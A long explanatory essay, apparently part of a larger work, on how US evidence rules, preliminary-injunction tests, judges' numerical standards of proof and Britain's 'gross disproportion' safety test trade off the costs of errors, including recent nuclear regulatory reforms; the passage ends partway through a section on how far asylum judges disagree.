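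The Standing Committee (2026), which supervises all the federal rules committees, then approved the change unanimously and recommended it to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the Conference's senior executive arm then intervened and the Justice Department abruptly withdrew its support. Law360 describes this as a setback, not a final rejection. Even if the Conference approved the amendment, the Supreme Court would still have to adopt it and submit it to Congress for a review period. The Judicial Conference said the amendment would take effect on December 1, 2027 if it cleared those steps on time. For now, prosecutors need only show that a recent conviction's value as evidence outweighs its prejudice.

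### Writing the burden into Rule 702

The rulemakers had more success in 2023 with a different amendment, this one to Rule 702 on expert witnesses. Before the jury hears an expert's opinion, such as an engineer's testimony that a faulty valve caused an explosion, the judge must decide whether the expert has enough facts and a reliable method. Rule 702 shows what can happen when a rule leaves out the burden of proof, although it is not a balancing test.

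The Supreme Court had held in 1987 that the side offering evidence must show that such preconditions are more likely than not met, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The rules did not mention this standard. Furman explains that many courts and lawyers had been treating the requirements as matters of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the engineer's method is reliable. Under the correct standard, the judge must exclude the opinion because that is below 50%. A judge who treats reliability as a question of how much weight the opinion deserves will admit it and leave the other side to attack it in cross-examination. This changes the default outcome from exclusion to admission, even though nobody has openly rejected the standard.

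The best-known count of how often courts overlooked the standard came from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporations and defence lawyers that campaigned for the amendment. It commissioned a review of more than 1,000 federal trial-court opinions on Rule 702 from 2020, and reported that about 65% did not cite the preponderance standard. The group had an interest in the result, because companies facing product-liability suits benefit when judges exclude the plaintiffs' experts. A judge can also apply a standard without citing it, so 65% is not an error rate. But the opinions are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

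Since December 2023, Rule 702 has required the side offering an expert to show the court that each condition is "more likely than not" satisfied. The amendment left the threshold unchanged but specified who must meet it, how much certainty is required and who decides, in the sentence judges apply.

An outsider can tell from an opinion whether the judge placed the burden on the right side. Errors in weighing prejudice under Rule 609 are harder to detect, because an opinion may look correct even if the judge underestimated how much a burglary conviction would prejudice the jury. Writing down the burden can therefore make part of a decision reviewable even when the estimates behind it are not.

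Once Rule 702 contained the preponderance standard, some people argued that every later amendment would have to repeat it, because leaving it out might suggest a lower standard. The committee now proposes to put the standard in Rule 104, which covers preliminary questions about admissibility. Unless another rule provides otherwise, the side offering evidence would have to prove any preliminary fact by a preponderance. U.S. Courts (2026) is taking public comments until February 15, 2027. The new sentence would help with a dispute over when a ten-year-old conviction ended, which is a question of fact. It is less clear whether it would also set how sure a judge must be that a conviction's value as evidence outweighs its prejudice, because that is a judgment about the facts.

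### Dividing the burden over deepfakes and AI evidence

The same committee has drafted a rule that would split a burden between the two sides when one claims that evidence is a deepfake, a realistic recording or image fabricated with AI. At present, the side offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, a party who claims that the video is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Today, a court might admit a video with a 40% chance of being genuine. Under the draft, the court would exclude it, but only if the challenger had met the first requirement.

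The Justice Department considers the existing rules adequate, and one committee member objected that the draft would create an imbalance between prosecution and defence. There is also little sign yet that courts need the draft, since only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The committee decided in May to keep the draft in reserve and consult technology experts.

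It also held back a draft rule on AI-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, such as the output of a program that compares two works of art. The party would have to show that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain the system. Under draft commentary in Furman, if nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party has not met its burden, although validation studies showing a low error rate could still be enough.

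## Preliminary injunctions: a formula offered to judges

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made before trial, that requires or forbids an action until the case is over. The judge has to rule quickly on partial evidence. American courts traditionally consider four factors: how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm (harm that a later award of money would not put right), how that harm compares with the harm an order would do to the defendant, and the public interest. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote these factors as an inequality.

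American Hospital Supply, a very large distributor, had an exclusive contract to sell surgical staplers made by Hospital Products, a small company close to insolvency. In June 1985, a day after the contract came up for renewal, Hospital Products declared it over. The distributor sued, and the trial judge ordered Hospital Products to honour the contract until trial. Two months later Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy.

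Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the order. Like Kaplan, he compared the expected costs of the two possible mistakes:

Grant the injunction only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it, and k is 1. Harm to the public counts toward Hp or Hd, depending on whether refusing or granting the order would cause it.

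Suppose P is 0.4, Hp is 100 and Hd is 50. Refusing the injunction has an expected harm of 0.4 × 100 = 40, and granting it has an expected harm of 0.6 × 50 = 30. The judge should grant it, even though the plaintiff will probably lose at trial. If P is 0.3, the figures are 30 and 35, and the judge should refuse. The result changes at P = Hd / (Hp + Hd), which here is one third. Two judges who agree about both harms will therefore rule differently if one puts the plaintiff's chances at 35% and the other at 32%, though few lawyers would claim to predict a trial that precisely.

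Posner described the inequality as "a distillation of the familiar four (sometimes five) factor test", not a new legal standard. Unlike a bare list of factors, it specifies how far a strong case can make up for a modest harm. But Posner did not put numbers into it. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he called the threatened loss "substantial" but hesitated to call it great. As a fallback, he reasoned that if the harms were equal, the distributor needed only a better than 50% chance of winning, and the trial judge's findings implied a much better chance than that.

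### A dissent that used the same threshold

Judge Swygert dissented, complaining that the majority never explained how to measure P, Hp or Hd. He doubted that anyone could. If the formula added nothing to the law, he asked, "why bother?" He expected lawyers to "dust off their calculators" and judges to take false comfort in the results. He thought injunction decisions had to stay flexible, and that the formula all but eliminated the trial judge's discretion.

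Yet Swygert's own analysis of the case fits the formula. He thought the plaintiff's harm was at most equal to the defendant's, and he applied an earlier ruling by Posner that required a plaintiff in that position to be more likely than not to win. The inequality gives the same threshold when Hp equals Hd. Swygert would have refused the injunction because he found the contract dispute "too close to call", while Posner thought the distributor's chances were good. They disagreed mainly about P, which the formula could not settle.

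Swygert also accused the majority of deciding the case afresh while claiming to defer to the trial judge. Posner had written that an appeals court should reverse only if it is strongly convinced that the trial judge went beyond "the permissible bounds of judgment". Swygert replied that the majority had invented harms the trial judge never found, and had upheld the order because it liked the result. A formula does little to stop judges from doing this if they don't state the values they assign to its terms.

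### What other judges did with it

The Seventh Circuit returned to the formula within weeks. Lawson, which sold industrial supplies, accused its competitor Avnet of raiding its sales staff. Avnet had contacted at least 57 of Lawson's 800 representatives, and seven had left. In *Lawson Products, Inc. v. Avnet, Inc*, Flaum (1986) upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. He called the formula a useful shorthand. It was "not a substitute for, but an aid to, judgment", he wrote, because P is a subjective estimate and the harms are rarely measurable.

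Flaum also pointed out that a yes-or-no inequality does not determine what kind of order a judge should make. Lawson wanted Avnet to leave Lawson's staff alone entirely, which would have hurt Avnet's legitimate recruiting. An order that only stopped Avnet from lying about Lawson would have harmed Avnet much less. Each possible order has its own Hp and Hd, so a judge could run the comparison for each one, but would have to guess more values.

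Other judges were less enthusiastic about the formula. In *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, another 1986 case, Judge Will saw the court's recent decisions as an attempt to "bury with kindness" Posner's revision of the law. The trial judge had weighed the traditional factors without the formula, and Will doubted that using it would have improved the result.

Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, found that trial judges had accepted the formula as the legal standard but filled in its terms with adjectives. In one case, a pipeline company sought an injunction to block a takeover. The judge was "hesitant to handicap a judicial contest", called the company's chances "a long shot" and refused. In *Nagy v. Custom Hoists*, the judge also refused an injunction, after finding a "moderate" risk of harm to the plaintiffs, roughly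 equal harm to the defendant and a "rather low" chance of success.

To Mullenix, this showed that the formula had added only an appearance of science. The judge in *Nagy* thought it had one real advantage, because a court could no longer announce that it "finds" irreparable injury without assessing how substantial the injury was. A reader of either opinion can check the reasoning, since the formula requires the court to refuse an injunction when the harms are equal and the plaintiff will probably lose. But these were easy cases for the formula. Numbers matter most when the plaintiff has a weak case but faces a large harm, and then "moderate" and "rather low" do not determine the answer.

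Mullenix also argued that the method contradicts itself, because if a judge can put a figure on the plaintiff's harm, money can compensate for it and the plaintiff doesn't need an injunction. *American Hospital Supply* itself is a counterexample. Posner considered the distributor's loss irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and might never pay, however accurately a court measured the damage. The objection is stronger for harms such as a lost reputation, which later payment may not repair.

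The Seventh Circuit kept the idea behind the formula but states it in words. Under its "sliding scale", a plaintiff with a stronger case can get an injunction with a less favourable balance of harms. A trial court in the circuit still described the test this way in 2025.

### Hardships that tip "sharply"

Other federal appeal courts express the same trade-off with an adverb. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the merits and the balance of hardships tips "sharply" in the plaintiff's favour, provided that irreparable harm is likely and the order serves the public interest. The Second Circuit, in New York, uses "decidedly" instead of "sharply".

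Rearranged, Posner's formula requires Hp / Hd to exceed (1 − P) / P, so a plaintiff with a weaker case must show a larger imbalance of harm. "Sharply" could refer to this larger imbalance rather than to a weighting factor above 1.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Plaintiff's harm must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | equal to the defendant's |
| 40% | 1.5 times the defendant's |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
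| 20% | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 times |

On this reading, k is still 1, and "sharply" only makes up for the plaintiff's weaker chance of winning. If "serious questions" means a 30% chance of winning, "sharply" should mean that the plaintiff stands to suffer a little over twice as much harm as the defendant. If it means a 10% chance, "sharply" should mean nine times as much. Neither phrase comes with a figure, whereas British safety regulators have suggested figures for "grossly".

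The Supreme Court put the sliding scale in doubt in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over whether the Navy's sonar training off California would harm marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, and said a plaintiff must establish four things: that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of equities favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

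Judges have disagreed about whether a plaintiff must satisfy each item separately. Suppose a plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning and faces a harm of 1,000, while the defendant faces a harm of 50. The formula favours the injunction, because 20% of 1,000 is 200 and 80% of 50 is only 40. A court that requires likely success will refuse it, however large the harm. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that she did not believe the Court had rejected the sliding scale. Lynch writes in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* that a minority of appeal courts nevertheless abandoned it after reading some of the Court's passing remarks literally. Lynch attributes the general tightening of the test to the Supreme Court's hostility towards certain rights, including voting and environmental protection.

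The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, can ask a court for a temporary order against an employer while its own case proceeds. Some courts had used an easier two-part test for these requests, which required reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law and a finding that an order would be "just and proper". In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told all courts to use the traditional four-part test, but it did not give the four factors weights.

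The Seventh Circuit now treats likelihood of success as ordinarily the most important factor. In *Minocqua Brewing Company LLC v. Daniel Hess* (Rovner, 2025), the court upheld the refusal of an injunction to a Wisconsin brewery that had lost its beer-garden permit and blamed the loss on its owner's political speech. The brewery admitted that it had repeatedly broken the permit's conditions, so it had no likelihood of success, and the court saw no need to balance the harms. The formula would also deny an injunction when P is close to zero, unless the plaintiff's harm is enormous.

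The word "extraordinary" may be creating a real margin against injunctions. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Bid for Labor Injunction Meets Seventh Circuit Pushback* (2026) reported an argument about whether workers' loss of union representation counts as irreparable harm. Judge Taibleson stressed that a preliminary injunction is an "extraordinary measure". If this means that the expected harm of refusing must be twice that of granting, the first example above becomes 40 against 60, and the judge should refuse. If it only means that plaintiffs must prove each factor properly, the judge should still grant the injunction.

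### Judges' own percentages

Swygert doubted that judges could put numbers on probabilities, but several researchers have asked them to do so for standards of proof. Judge Jack Weinstein asked his own colleagues in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a case in the Eastern District of New York. He had to decide how certain he must be that a defendant belonged to organised crime before giving him a longer sentence, and he printed the percentages that ten judges in his district attached to four standards of proof.

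All ten judges put "preponderance of the evidence" at just over 50%. For "beyond a reasonable doubt", nine gave figures from 76% to 95%, and the tenth could not estimate it numerically. One judge put an intermediate standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing", at 90%, above the same judge's 85% for reasonable doubt. By Kaplan's formula, a judge who convicts at 76% treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who requires 95% treats it as 19 times as bad.

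Larger surveys found similar averages. Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) drew on a postal survey in which judges translated the phrases into probabilities. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) covered nine standards, with answers from 195 federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) compares both with a newer survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts. The last column gives the standard deviation of the newer answers, a measure of their spread.

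| Standard | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | 124 judges | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | not compared | 31% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | not compared | 46% | 50% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 56% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | not compared | not compared | 55% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | not compared | not compared | 73% | 10.6 |
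| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 89% | 90% | 90% | 7.0 |

The average for reasonable doubt has barely moved in four decades. "Substantial probability" matters more for injunctions, because the District of Columbia's highest court equates it with the likelihood of success that a plaintiff must show. A judge one standard deviation below the average would require about 38%, and a judge one standard deviation above it about 73%. A plaintiff with an even chance of winning would satisfy the first judge but not the second, even if the two judges agreed about everything else. The 124 judges were a convenience sample from training conferences, and a percentage on a questionnaire may not match how a judge rules. Still, neither the judges' experience nor how they got their posts explained much of the variation.

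Courts disagree about using such numbers. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts a 1983 Nevada case in which the trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about "seven and a half" on a scale of ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling the concept of reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative". In 2004, by contrast, the District of Columbia's highest court relied on Simon and Mahan's figures to overturn a robbery finding based solely on an eyewitness who had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* quotes the dissenting judge, who called the search for such figures a search for "fool's gold". It also quotes Posner, who wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities were unlikely to help juries deliberate.

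### Numbers in jurors' instructions

Experiments give some support for using numbers. In 1985 Kagehiro and Stanton gave students acting as jurors different definitions of the standard of proof. Changing the legal wording had no effect on verdicts, but when the researchers gave the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, higher percentages led to fewer verdicts against the defendant, as they should. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern and adds that combining a legal definition with a number also worked.

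Verbal definitions of reasonable doubt can affect jurors, though less reliably than numerical ones. Kerr and colleagues, with 645 students in 1976, and Horowitz and Kirkpatrick, with 480 adults eligible for jury service in 1996, found that some changes to the wording had an effect. But MacCoun and Kerr found in 1988 that the legal definition made no difference.

The case for numbers is weaker when the goal is agreement between jurors. An experiment with 704 participants, who read an account of an armed robbery, found that a numerical instruction did not make people understand or apply reasonable doubt more consistently than the usual wording. This is consistent with Kagehiro and Stanton, because a higher number can make a whole group more cautious while its members still disagree about how strong the evidence is. A juror who knows the threshold is 91% must still decide whether the evidence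 reaches it, just as a judge using Posner's formula must still estimate P.

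## Gross disproportion in British safety law

Unlike American judges, British safety regulators have suggested figures for what counts as "grossly" disproportionate, though they insist that no case can be decided on a figure alone.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the two phrases as the same test. Regulators use the gross disproportion test to interpret both.

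Breaking this duty is a crime. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, explain that the prosecution only has to show that the employer exposed someone to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Companies face unlimited fines, and individuals face up to two years in prison.

### The computation in Edwards

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a personal-injury claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must make "a computation", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. To escape liability, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

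The gross disproportion test sets k above 1 and places the burden of proof on the employer. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

It doesn't matter whether the employer can afford the measure. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, applies the same standard to every operator, whatever its size or resources. The Court of Appeal pointed out in a 1999 case that otherwise workers at small firms could face more danger than those at large ones.

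The computation also leaves out most of the value of the activity. An inspector at a nuclear power station asks only whether the next safety measure is worth its cost, not whether the electricity is worth the danger. ONR believes it has no legal authority to consider "keeping the lights on" or the need to cut carbon emissions. A separate procedure, called regulatory justification, determines whether the benefits of a use of radiation outweigh the harm to health.

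### Three bands of risk

How large a disproportion counts as gross depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. In 1988 HSE divided risks into three bands, originally for nuclear power stations:

- **Unacceptable** risks are too high even for people used to dangerous work, such as miners or offshore fishing crews.
- **Tolerable** risks are ones that society will live with in return for some benefit, provided that they are as low as reasonably practicable.
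- **Broadly acceptable** risks are like those of crossing the road or taking a train.

HSE proposed that a one-in-a-million annual risk of death from work activities is broadly acceptable for a member of the public. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, gives this figure. ONR has turned the bands into nine numerical targets, each with an upper level and a lower objective. If a risk is above the upper level, ONR expects urgent action and may shut the plant. Once a risk falls to the lower objective, inspectors do not usually ask for further reductions.

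Inspectors use the bands to decide where to spend their time, but the bands don't replace the legal duty. An operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be running an unacceptable risk. Even when a risk is broadly acceptable, the law still requires the operator to take any further reasonably practicable precaution.

### The regulators' figures

The best-known figures come from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE told the inquiry that the costs of reducing risks to workers could be up to three times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. ONR still cites these figures and attributes them to John Locke, a former head of HSE.

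Other guidance gives slightly different numbers. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, suggests a factor of "at least 1 (and possibly at least 2)" for risks that are almost broadly acceptable and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between the two, the factor is a matter of professional judgement. Fingleton found that nuclear operators and regulators in practice used a factor of 1, at which "grossly" has no effect, at ONR's lower objective and a factor of 10 at its upper level.

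Because the factor increases with the risk, the spending that the law requires can rise much faster than the risk does. Suppose a filter would halve the risk to people living near a plant. If the risk is low, the benefit might be £100,000 and the factor 2, so the operator must fit the filter if it costs up to £200,000. If the risk were ten times higher, the benefit would be £1 million and the factor could be 10, so the limit would be £10 million, which is fifty times as much. The rights argument for a margin could justify this, since people who already bear a heavy risk arguably have a stronger claim to protection.

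HSE says it "has not formulated an algorithm" for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. The figures are therefore starting points, and an inspector may depart from them.

### A £5 million measure

Analysts compare money with lives using a value of preventing a fatality, which is based partly on what people are willing to pay to reduce small risks. HSE used about £1 million in its major-hazards guidance, and Elliott and Appleby cite a later Department for Transport figure of £1.5 million. HSE raises the value as living standards rise, so this example assumes a round £2 million.

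A chemical plant has an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. A new shut-off system would cost £5 million and remove that risk for 20 years. It would prevent an expected 50 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1 death, valued at £2 million, so the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. The company must install the system if the disproportion factor is 3, but may leave it out if the factor is 2.

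The result is just as sensitive to the estimated chance of an accident.

| Estimated chance of the accident per year | Deaths prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 25 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 5 | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
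| 1 in 500 | 2 | 1.25 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |

HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The last three rows differ by only a factor of four, so two competent analysts could easily disagree by enough to change the answer. A higher estimate may also move the risk towards the unacceptable band, where the disproportion factor is larger, so an error in the estimate can affect both sides of the comparison.

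Smaller choices, such as the rate used to discount future costs and benefits, can also change the result. Discounting counts future amounts for less than present ones. HSE's guidance uses 3.5% a year for costs but an effective 1.5% for health and safety benefits. If the deaths prevented are spread evenly over 20 years, discounting them at 1.5% raises the ratio of cost to benefit from 2.5 to about 2.9. With a disproportion factor of 3, the system is still compulsory. An analyst who mistakenly applied 3.5% to the benefits would get a ratio of about 3.4 and conclude that the company could leave the system out.

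The company can also overstate the cost. ONR lets operators count profit lost while a plant is shut down, but only if the safety measure causes the shutdown or makes it longer. If £2 million of the £5 million is lost profit from a maintenance shutdown that would have happened anyway, the true cost is £3 million. The ratio falls to 1.5, so the system becomes compulsory even at a factor of 2.

### What an inspector reviews

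Most decisions don't require this kind of calculation. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, the standards that regulators accept as satisfying the law for a particular kind of hazard. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions and safety professionals. An employer who wants to do something different must show that it works at least as well.

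Good practice makes decisions more consistent because people have done the weighing once for a whole category of hazard. It is looser than the kind of blanket rule the US Supreme Court rejected in *Sprint*, because it has no legal force of its own and an employer can depart from it. It is less useful for a new technology, which may have no established practice. The employer and the inspector must then compare risk and sacrifice directly, probably with less experience to base their estimates on.

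For complex or dangerous sites, the operator sets out its reasoning in a written safety case. ONR's guide reduces the inspector's task to asking what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. To answer these questions, an inspector examines four main things.

1. **The options.** The operator should start with the safest option and record every alternative, including partial measures and combinations. A company that compares a £5 million shut-off system only with doing nothing may have missed a £500,000 alarm that would remove half the risk.
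2. **Good practice.** The inspector checks that the operator has followed the relevant standards or can justify a different approach. Official codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by published guidance from regulators.
3. **The cost-benefit analysis.** If there is one, the inspector checks what the operator has counted as a cost or a benefit. The analysis may support the argument but cannot be the whole of it, and it cannot justify ignoring good practice.
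4. **The sensitivity analysis.** The operator varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes, as in the table above.

The fourth check is especially important because the company bears the burden of proof. It will struggle to show gross disproportion if its conclusion holds at 1 in 2,000 but fails at 1 in 1,000 and it can't say which figure is right. In its major-hazards guidance, HSE similarly expects employers to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face when the uncertainty is large.

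That guidance also requires the inspection or assessment team to judge gross disproportion together, which may reduce the influence of one unusually strict or lenient inspector. If the dispute continues, a court may make the final decision.

A reviewer can learn more from such a file than an appeals court can learn from a trial judge's unexplained ruling to admit evidence. If an inspector rejects the company's case, both sides can see whether they disagree about the accident rate, the cost or the disproportion factor. But much of the reasoning is still qualitative, and nothing requires the inspector to say what factor would have been enough.

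### Whether Edwards supports the factors

Elliott and Appleby argue that HSE has relied too heavily on *Edwards*. The case was a civil claim about an older mining law, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act. Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about the risk and the sacrifice, so the court never applied the test he described.

Later cases are no clearer. A few years after *Edwards*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham*. None of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". Three preferred a formula from 1938, under which the only question was whether the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about deafness caused by factory noise, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss"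 on the statute's wording. The two dissenting judges referred to the test. Fingleton found that lawyers disagree about whether Mance's remark is binding.

ONR still treats *Edwards* and later rulings as good law. Even if that is right, nobody can derive disproportion factors of 2, 3 or 10 from those rulings. They are regulators' policy, and a court could decide that some other disproportion was gross, or that an ordinary disproportion was enough.

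Elliott and Appleby also want criminal law to demand less of employers than civil law does, because an employer should have to do something worse to be convicted than to owe compensation. In civil cases, they would make an employer liable for omitting a measure that cost less than £1.5 million per death prevented, but they suggest a limit of about £0.5 million for a crime. With the same £1.5 million value, HSE's factor of 3 would make it a crime to omit a measure costing up to £4.5 million per death prevented, nine times their criminal limit.

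The paper's general point is reasonable, but its argument for the lower figure has a gap. It argues that a measure must be clearly worth its cost because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But the paper also says that the employer must prove that a further measure was not reasonably practicable, so uncertainty about costs and benefits counts against the employer. The paper's proposal would therefore require changing who bears the burden of proof as well as the margin.

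The vagueness of the test has worried politicians too. In 2006 a House of Lords committee warned that ambiguous concepts of risk could encourage excessive caution. In 2008 a House of Commons committee asked for the Law Commission, which reviews English law, to examine the phrase "reasonably practicable", but the government refused. HSE accepts that case-by-case judgement can be difficult, but values the freedom it gives employers to choose how to control a risk. A fixed list of precautions would be easier to apply consistently, but it could require a precaution that makes no sense at a particular site.

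### Spending on very small risks

The strongest recent evidence of overspending comes from the taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. He concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because operators and regulators were too cautious about small risks.

One example is ONR's lower objective for radiation reaching the public in normal operation. ONR starts with a one in a million chance of death per year and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying. Dividing the risk by that rate gives an objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. ONR treats its objective as a guide to when inspectors can stop asking operators to do more, but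 Fingleton found that operators and regulators treat it as a true target.

The taskforce also reported that, during the British regulatory assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the designers added expensive ventilation filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the same 5% assumption and the £2 million value make the reduction worth about a penny per person per year. Even at a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require spending only ten pence per person per year.

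A large k therefore cannot explain the filters, because almost any explicit comparison of cost and benefit would probably have ruled them out. Fingleton found that most nuclear ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments and that operators rarely analyse costs. Many operators add another precaution because they expect that to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator. The regulator may then say that a proposal is not good enough without explaining what would be.

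Good practice can also raise costs. Some inspectors asked the same reactor's designers to follow a 30-centimetre limit on lifting spent fuel because Sizewell B had one, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative needed a ramp in a structure 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. Fingleton contrasts this with the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection.

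These cases show that disproportionate spending happens, but not how common it is. The taskforce had a brief to speed up nuclear projects, and it did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. HSE could also reply that the overspending goes against its guidance, whose list of fallacies includes the idea that ALARP requires every possible control.

Elliott and Appleby raise a different objection for public services. A hospital has a fixed budget, so £5 million spent on preventing one workplace death can't be spent on treating patients, which might save more lives. They think the limit should depend on the available budget. That would protect patients, but hospital workers could lose a safety measure that a private employer would have to provide.

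### The taskforce's replacement test and its aftermath

Fingleton recommended dropping "grossly" and asking whether a measure is proportionate. The decision-maker would consider the type of hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". The last factor would include some of the activity's value in the comparison for the first time.

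This could reduce overspending, but it might not make decisions more consistent. Like the five factors that American judges use for prior convictions, the list has no weights, so one inspector could stress the severity of an accident and another the need for electricity. Fingleton's other proposals would do more to limit this variation. He wanted wider use of cost-benefit analysis. He also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as already low enough unless it had "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This would reverse the default for small risks, because ONR would have to justify asking for further reductions.

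The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. Fingleton wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate", but the government's detailed response in March, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promised to define it in legislation. An annex to the response refers instead to a legal definition of "proportionality", so it is unclear whether the definition will keep the word "grossly". The government planned to consult by summer 2026 and finish before the end of the year. It also promised an expert panel to report by June on how the nuclear sector applies the three bands. The panel would not change HSE's bands or the legal dose limits.

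Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported in September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

The regulators have moved faster on matters that do not need legislation. ONR has published shorter guidance on safety cases and has told inspectors, in a policy, that good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026) reports that ONR also consulted over the summer on new assessment principles and will publish the final version in December. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* leaves the interpretation of case law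 to other guidance, so it will not settle the argument over *Edwards*.

The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by a group of barristers, warned that replacing gross disproportion could alter the standard for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act, not only nuclear power. The government has promised not to reduce the protection of workers or the public, but a lower factor will be hard to reconcile with that promise. The chemical company in the example would have to install its £5 million system at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 1. If it did not install the system, the people nearby would be less safe unless it spent the money on something that protected them better.

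*UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in November that the government still intended to complete its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027. The gross disproportion test applies until the law changes.

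## How far deciders differ: asylum judges and research ethics committees

Under Rule 403, small differences in scoring led invented judges to opposite rulings on the same photograph. Researchers measure how far real deciders differ either by comparing people who receive similar mixes of cases or by giving many people the same case.

### Two ways to measure disagreement

The first method works where an office assigns cases at random. If two judges each get hundreds of cases this way, both should get about the same share of strong ones, so a large gap between their grant rates probably comes from the judges. The method uses real decisions with real consequences, but a grant rate is an average, and averages can hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. The gap between their rates shows only the minimum amount of disagreement. If one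 judge grants 5% and another 88%, they would disagree on at least 83% of a shared caseload. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, who studied federal sentencing, treat differences between averages as only the visible part of the disagreement.

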